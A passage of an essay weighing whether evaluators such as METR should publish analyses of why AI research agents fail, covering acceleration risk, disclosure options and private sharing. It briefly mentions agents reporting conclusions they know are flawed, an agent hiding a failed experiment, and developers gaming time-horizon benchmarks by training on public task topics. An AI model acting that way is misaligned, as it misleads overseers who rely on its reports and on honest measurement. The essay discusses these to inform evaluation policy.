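A METR researcher, speaking personally, argued instead that companies already believe AI could soon improve itself and the public doesn't, so telling the public reduces an imbalance. If METR's graph were mainly driving investment, the researcher would expect companies to ask METR how to make models more agentic, and to set targets such as a 16-hour horizon by a certain quarter. A commenter who apparently works at a leading laboratory said that the laboratory cares about long tasks for reasons that have nothing to do with METR's benchmark. This is only modest evidence, because companies may have targets that outsiders never see.

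An analysis of why agents fail is unlikely to excite investors as much as a chart of rising scores. It is more useful to engineers, although those at leading companies have better data of their own. Christiano's estimate should therefore be adjusted for failure analyses, with a smaller investment effect and a larger roadmap effect. If he was right that investment causes most of the acceleration, publishing a failure analysis should cause less acceleration overall than publishing a score.

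The premise about precautions is the most important and the hardest to test. METR's study of four companies' internal models shows that evaluators can now get access they did not have in 2023. METR (2026) used that kind of access to review Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated research was low, and publicly concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. Its criticisms included the size and framing of the staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. This is the kind of scrutiny Christiano hoped for, but there is no good public example of a company delaying a model or tightening its security because of a published failure analysis.

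His conclusion can hold even if his estimates are quite far off. If the benefits are half what he thought and the costs are three times as high, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 10 falls to 1.7, which still favors sharing, but a ratio of 5 falls to 0.8, which doesn't. Errors of that size are entirely possible, since he called the original numbers a wild guess.

### Objections to publishing

One reader of Christiano's essay worried that an analysis might someday lead to a large jump in capability. If so, most of the harm would come from a few rare cases, and the average effect of a report could be misleading. The rough calculation of lead time gave an expected gain of about half a day for one diagnosis. A 1% chance of bringing progress forward by 60 days would add 0.6 days, more than doubling that estimate.

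Christiano replies that progress depends on talent, chips, money and many other things, so no single piece of information is likely to have a huge effect. The history of research agents so far supports him. AIRA2's gains, for example, came mostly from more hardware and from several repairs working together. The reader wanted evaluators only to be ready to reconsider sharing, which seems reasonable. Evaluators who have tested a repair are well placed to do this because they know the size of the gain before anyone else does, while those who publish an untested diagnosis don't know it in advance.

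A second objection is that evaluations help laboratories without changing policy. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, wrote in early 2025 that she could see no safety benefit in a new benchmark. In her view, "there is no scientific result that will do the advocacy work for us", though people had once hoped that alarming results would shock lawmakers into acting. She thought people know too little about advanced AI to understand what a finding implies, so it has to come with recommendations, policies and enforcement.

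Jim Babcock replied that evaluations also help experts understand the situation. Others point out that a law restricting dangerous AI needs a way to define its threshold, and that politicians who doubt AI will matter may still agree to rules that take effect only if AI passes a given test. These replies apply better to tests than to failure analyses, because a legislator can write a score into a rule more easily than a finding that agents give up on good ideas too soon.

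*Measuring is not enough anymore* suggests a partial answer to Elmore, which is to choose measurements that imply what developers should do. A test of whether people can monitor an AI's reasoning, for example, implies that a company should make its models easier to monitor. Evaluators could apply this to failure analyses by focusing on failures that affect safety, such as agents reporting conclusions they know to be flawed. Fixing that failure would make agents more useful, but also easier to trust.

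Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, raised a more basic problem in 2023. He thought evaluations had a good chance of giving people a false sense of security, because they might not measure the real dangers. Even if they did measure them, he saw no workable plan for what to do next. He expected developers either to carry on regardless or to realize they were in serious trouble and have to switch to a very different approach. He preferred work on hard limits to AI capabilities. He could imagine evaluations helping to set and enforce those limits, but did not expect anyone to use them that way.

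The companies' safety frameworks tie precautions to what a model can do, so they are a partial plan of the kind Soares found missing. But it is still unclear where the thresholds should be. METR's David Rein said in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) that METR's main concern was a rapid acceleration once AI does most of the work of improving AI. Asked what time horizon would signal this, he said METR did not have nearly as good an answer as it wanted. He said a horizon of about 40 hours would make its staff much more concerned, but he had become less sure of that rule after a METR experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

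False reassurance is a particular danger with failure analyses, because a list of what agents do badly can easily sound comforting. Evaluators can reduce this danger by reporting successes in the same detail, as Kirgis and colleagues did with the agents' engineering. Withholding the analysis wouldn't solve the problem, because a rejection reported without it sounds even more comforting.

### What safety researchers thought in 2023

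Ajeya Cotra faced a similar decision in 2023, when she worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work. She wanted to fund benchmarks for agents and studies of AI's real-world effects, but expected this work to bring superhuman AI somewhat closer. She worried about the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many people can take an action alone, the person most optimistic about it tends to go ahead, even if most of the others think it is harmful.

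To find out whether she was that person, Cotra sent a survey to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full time for several years on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and 30 replied. She tried to include people from universities, AI companies, policy organizations and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

| View of the funding plan | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Leaning positive | 14 |
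| No idea | 4 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Their first reactions were less enthusiastic. Sixteen liked the plan immediately and 11 felt torn. Soares was among those who had no idea whether it would help. Habryka leaned in favor but said it depended on whether the money went to advancing agents. He thought a $5 million project to train leading models on many different game environments would be bad, but training runs costing less than $1 million were probably good on balance.

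The result is fairly strong evidence that Cotra was not acting against the consensus of this community. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply were opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favor. But Cotra chose whom to ask, and people who work on AI safety may overestimate what their field's research achieves. Cotra also disclosed that she was married to Christiano, which made ARC Evals ineligible for the money.

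The larger problem for failure analyses is that Cotra asked her respondents whether to fund the measurement of capabilities, and they might have felt differently about publishing the reasons agents fail. Open Philanthropy granted $25 million but excluded projects whose main purpose was to design better agents. It accepted that some projects would improve agents incidentally while establishing how well current ones performed. A failure analysis that includes a tested repair is close to the boundary between these two kinds of project, and it is unclear from the survey how respondents would have voted on it. The replies are also three years old, and agents were much weaker then.

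### Degrees of disclosure

Evaluators can release less than everything, but cutting detail often costs outside researchers more than it costs developers.

| What the evaluator releases | What developers lose | What outside researchers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Only counts of failure types | Examples and causes | Any way to check the labels |
| Everything, after a delay | Some or all of the time they would have saved | Evidence about current models |
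| The analysis without logs or tasks | Failures the evaluator overlooked, and tasks to train on | The means to repeat or reinterpret the study |
| Everything, privately to developers | Nothing, if they are among the recipients | Everything |
| Everything, privately to governments | Everything, unless an official passes it on | Everything the government doesn't publish |
| Everything, publicly | Nothing | Nothing |

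Releasing only counts is probably a bad compromise, though it looks cautious. A leading laboratory that learns that agents often misread silent logs can search its own records for examples, while an academic without such records has to trust the evaluator's counts. The categories in EXP-Bench show how unreliable those counts could be.

Even a list of topics can influence developers. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data contain only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that the topic of each is public. A laboratory could raise its result by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. This would improve the score more than the agent's general ability, so publishing the topics could mislead forecasters at least as much as it helps developers.

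A commenter on Christiano's essay suggested a different way to release less, in which an evaluator would publish the best result on each task without naming the model that achieved it. The public would learn what AI can do, and companies would have less to compete over. The equivalent for a failure analysis would be to report the failures that all leading models share. But outside researchers could then no longer compare models. That comparison was essential in PaperBench, because preventing early stopping helped two models and hurt a third.

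Delay works best against developers who would soon have found the problem themselves. If an evaluator holds a report for 90 days, a laboratory that would have needed 30 days to make the same diagnosis gains nothing from the report, while a start-up that would have needed 180 days still gets the diagnosis 90 days sooner. If the aim is to avoid helping the leaders, a short delay may therefore achieve most of what is possible. In 2023, ARC Evals said that it might later publish the material it had withheld, once the risk was clearly minimal.

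A report quickly becomes less useful to forecasters the longer it is delayed. Rein's best guess, made with very low confidence, was that time horizons were doubling every four months. At that rate, the best horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 in six months, so a report held for that long describes agents far behind the current ones. Delay matters less for research on how failures change over several years. An evaluator could also publish the overall result at once and hold back only the logs.

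Withholding logs stops developers from searching them for failures that nobody has described. But ARC Evals planned to share some of its unpublished material with AI laboratories and policymakers, and invited safety researchers to request access. If that material included the agents' weaknesses, the organizations best able to improve agents could have received it. The redactions would then mainly have affected independent developers, such as the developer of Auto-GPT.

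METR is now more open about its own work, but it is strict about companies' secrets. According to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR's agents are public, it eventually publishes much of its methodology, tasks and infrastructure, and it has put some individual logs online. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see what the model writes, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". Except in official communications, staff should also avoid saying that no laboratory is close to being able to do a particular task, because a comment like that from someone with access to unreleased models would reveal what those models can't do.

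METR also keeps most of its tasks private. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that 34 of the 228 tasks, or about 15%, are public, and each of these comes with a request not to train on it. The private tasks provide a check on the public ones. Without the public tasks, the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons change by only 5% to 10%.

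A drop that large could mean that Anthropic had trained the model on the public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not, and METR suspects that the small number of tasks caused the drop. Nearly all of the difference came from the RE-Bench problems, which are optimization problems, and Opus 4.6 is good at those in general. Outsiders can't examine the private tasks to check this explanation, but training on public tasks can't easily distort a measurement made with private ones.

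The METR researcher who defended the time-horizon graph said benchmark integrity was the main reason METR kept its tasks private. METR had made other choices to avoid encouraging a race, such as not publishing a leaderboard and not coloring the points on its original graph by company. It could go further by publishing less often or seeking less publicity. The researcher found these options unappealing for now but thought that might change.

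### Private sharing

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes rules for who should receive which information from AI developers. Developers would share details of how they build their models only with governments. They would share information about risks with governments, independent experts, and other developers that contribute information of their own.

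A failure analysis doesn't fit neatly into either group. Kolt and colleagues classify signs that a model can plan over long periods as risk information, which other developers would receive. But an explanation of why its plans fail is also a guide to building a better planner. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups overlap and don't offer a precise way to separate them. Sending failure analyses only to developers is the worst choice for limiting the roadmap effect, because the analyses would reach people who could use them to speed up capability work but not people who could use them to argue for precautions.

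Private sharing with governments avoids much of this problem. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, sixteen companies have already agreed to give trusted actors, including their home governments, details that they can't make public (Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*). The agreement concerns how companies assess and manage risks, so it wouldn't automatically cover an evaluator's diagnosis. Governments would also need staff who could understand a research agent's logs and keep them secure.

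The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, generally prefers voluntary channels to formal incident reports for less serious events and warning signs. Most agent failures in machine learning research are even milder, since nobody is harmed when an agent writes a bad paper. A voluntary channel might still suit the few that matter for safety, such as when an agent hides a failed experiment. But if only companies had access to the channel, independent researchers would lose the evidence they need to say how common such behavior is.

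METR's first report on risks from agents inside AI companies had both private and public versions. According to METR's summary, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies and let them approve the non-public evidence that would appear in public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that the companies also saw a draft of the public version a week before publication, for information, not approval. METR removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and readers can't always tell where. It also offered the companies a "silent exit option", and says that its need for good relationships with them affected the design of the process.

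Readers learn much more this way than if the companies had refused access, but they have to trust METR's judgment about which missing details mattered. The companies also still know more than anyone else about their own agents' weaknesses. Readers are probably becoming more dependent on evaluators. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), AI developers' average openness score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, although the index had also added new criteria and companies.

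### Full release

Kirgis and colleagues released nearly everything from the shadow evaluations and invited other experts to judge the agents' work. They held back material for one project, which they could release once the original paper is public. Outsiders can already use the other project's logs to test the disputed explanations of why the agents failed.

The expert reviews are probably the most useful part for developers. Reviews of two papers are too few to matter much, but the owners of a much larger collection could keep the reviews private and use them to test automated judges that researchers submit.

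Outsiders may not need every detail. Rein doubted that narrow tests of single skills would help us understand models, because models perform so inconsistently, and he preferred broader tests that resemble the real work. If he is right, a policymaker can learn more from whether an agent completes a realistic project than from a catalog of its mistakes. Other researchers still need the logs to check whether the agent failed for the reason the evaluator gave.

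Withholding part of a repair may achieve little once the result is public. If a developer read only that o1 did much better on PaperBench once it had to keep going and work in small steps, they could build a similar scaffold without seeing the prompts. To hold back a powerful repair, evaluators would have to leave out the idea as well as the code, and then outsiders would lose the best evidence that the diagnosis was correct.

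### Restricting the model

A company can also limit how much its model helps with AI research, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This can slow people down even when they know exactly what to fix, because it limits their ability to fix it. A small group that depends on Fable 5 to turn a published diagnosis into a better scaffold would get less help, wherever the diagnosis came from.

Users can get around the restriction by switching to another model, including one they can download and modify. Anthropic may also have unrestricted versions for its own researchers. If so, the restriction would slow everyone except one of the developers closest to automating AI research. It also affects safety researchers, whose experiments often look much like capability work.

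It also makes it harder to interpret failures such as Fable 5's unsuccessful attempt to repair the scaffold for the shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues plan to use Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 in larger follow-up experiments. If Fable 5 does badly, forecasters could mistake the effect of a company's policy for a limit of current AI. Anthropic could prevent this by giving evaluators an unrestricted version under confidentiality rules like those METR already follows.
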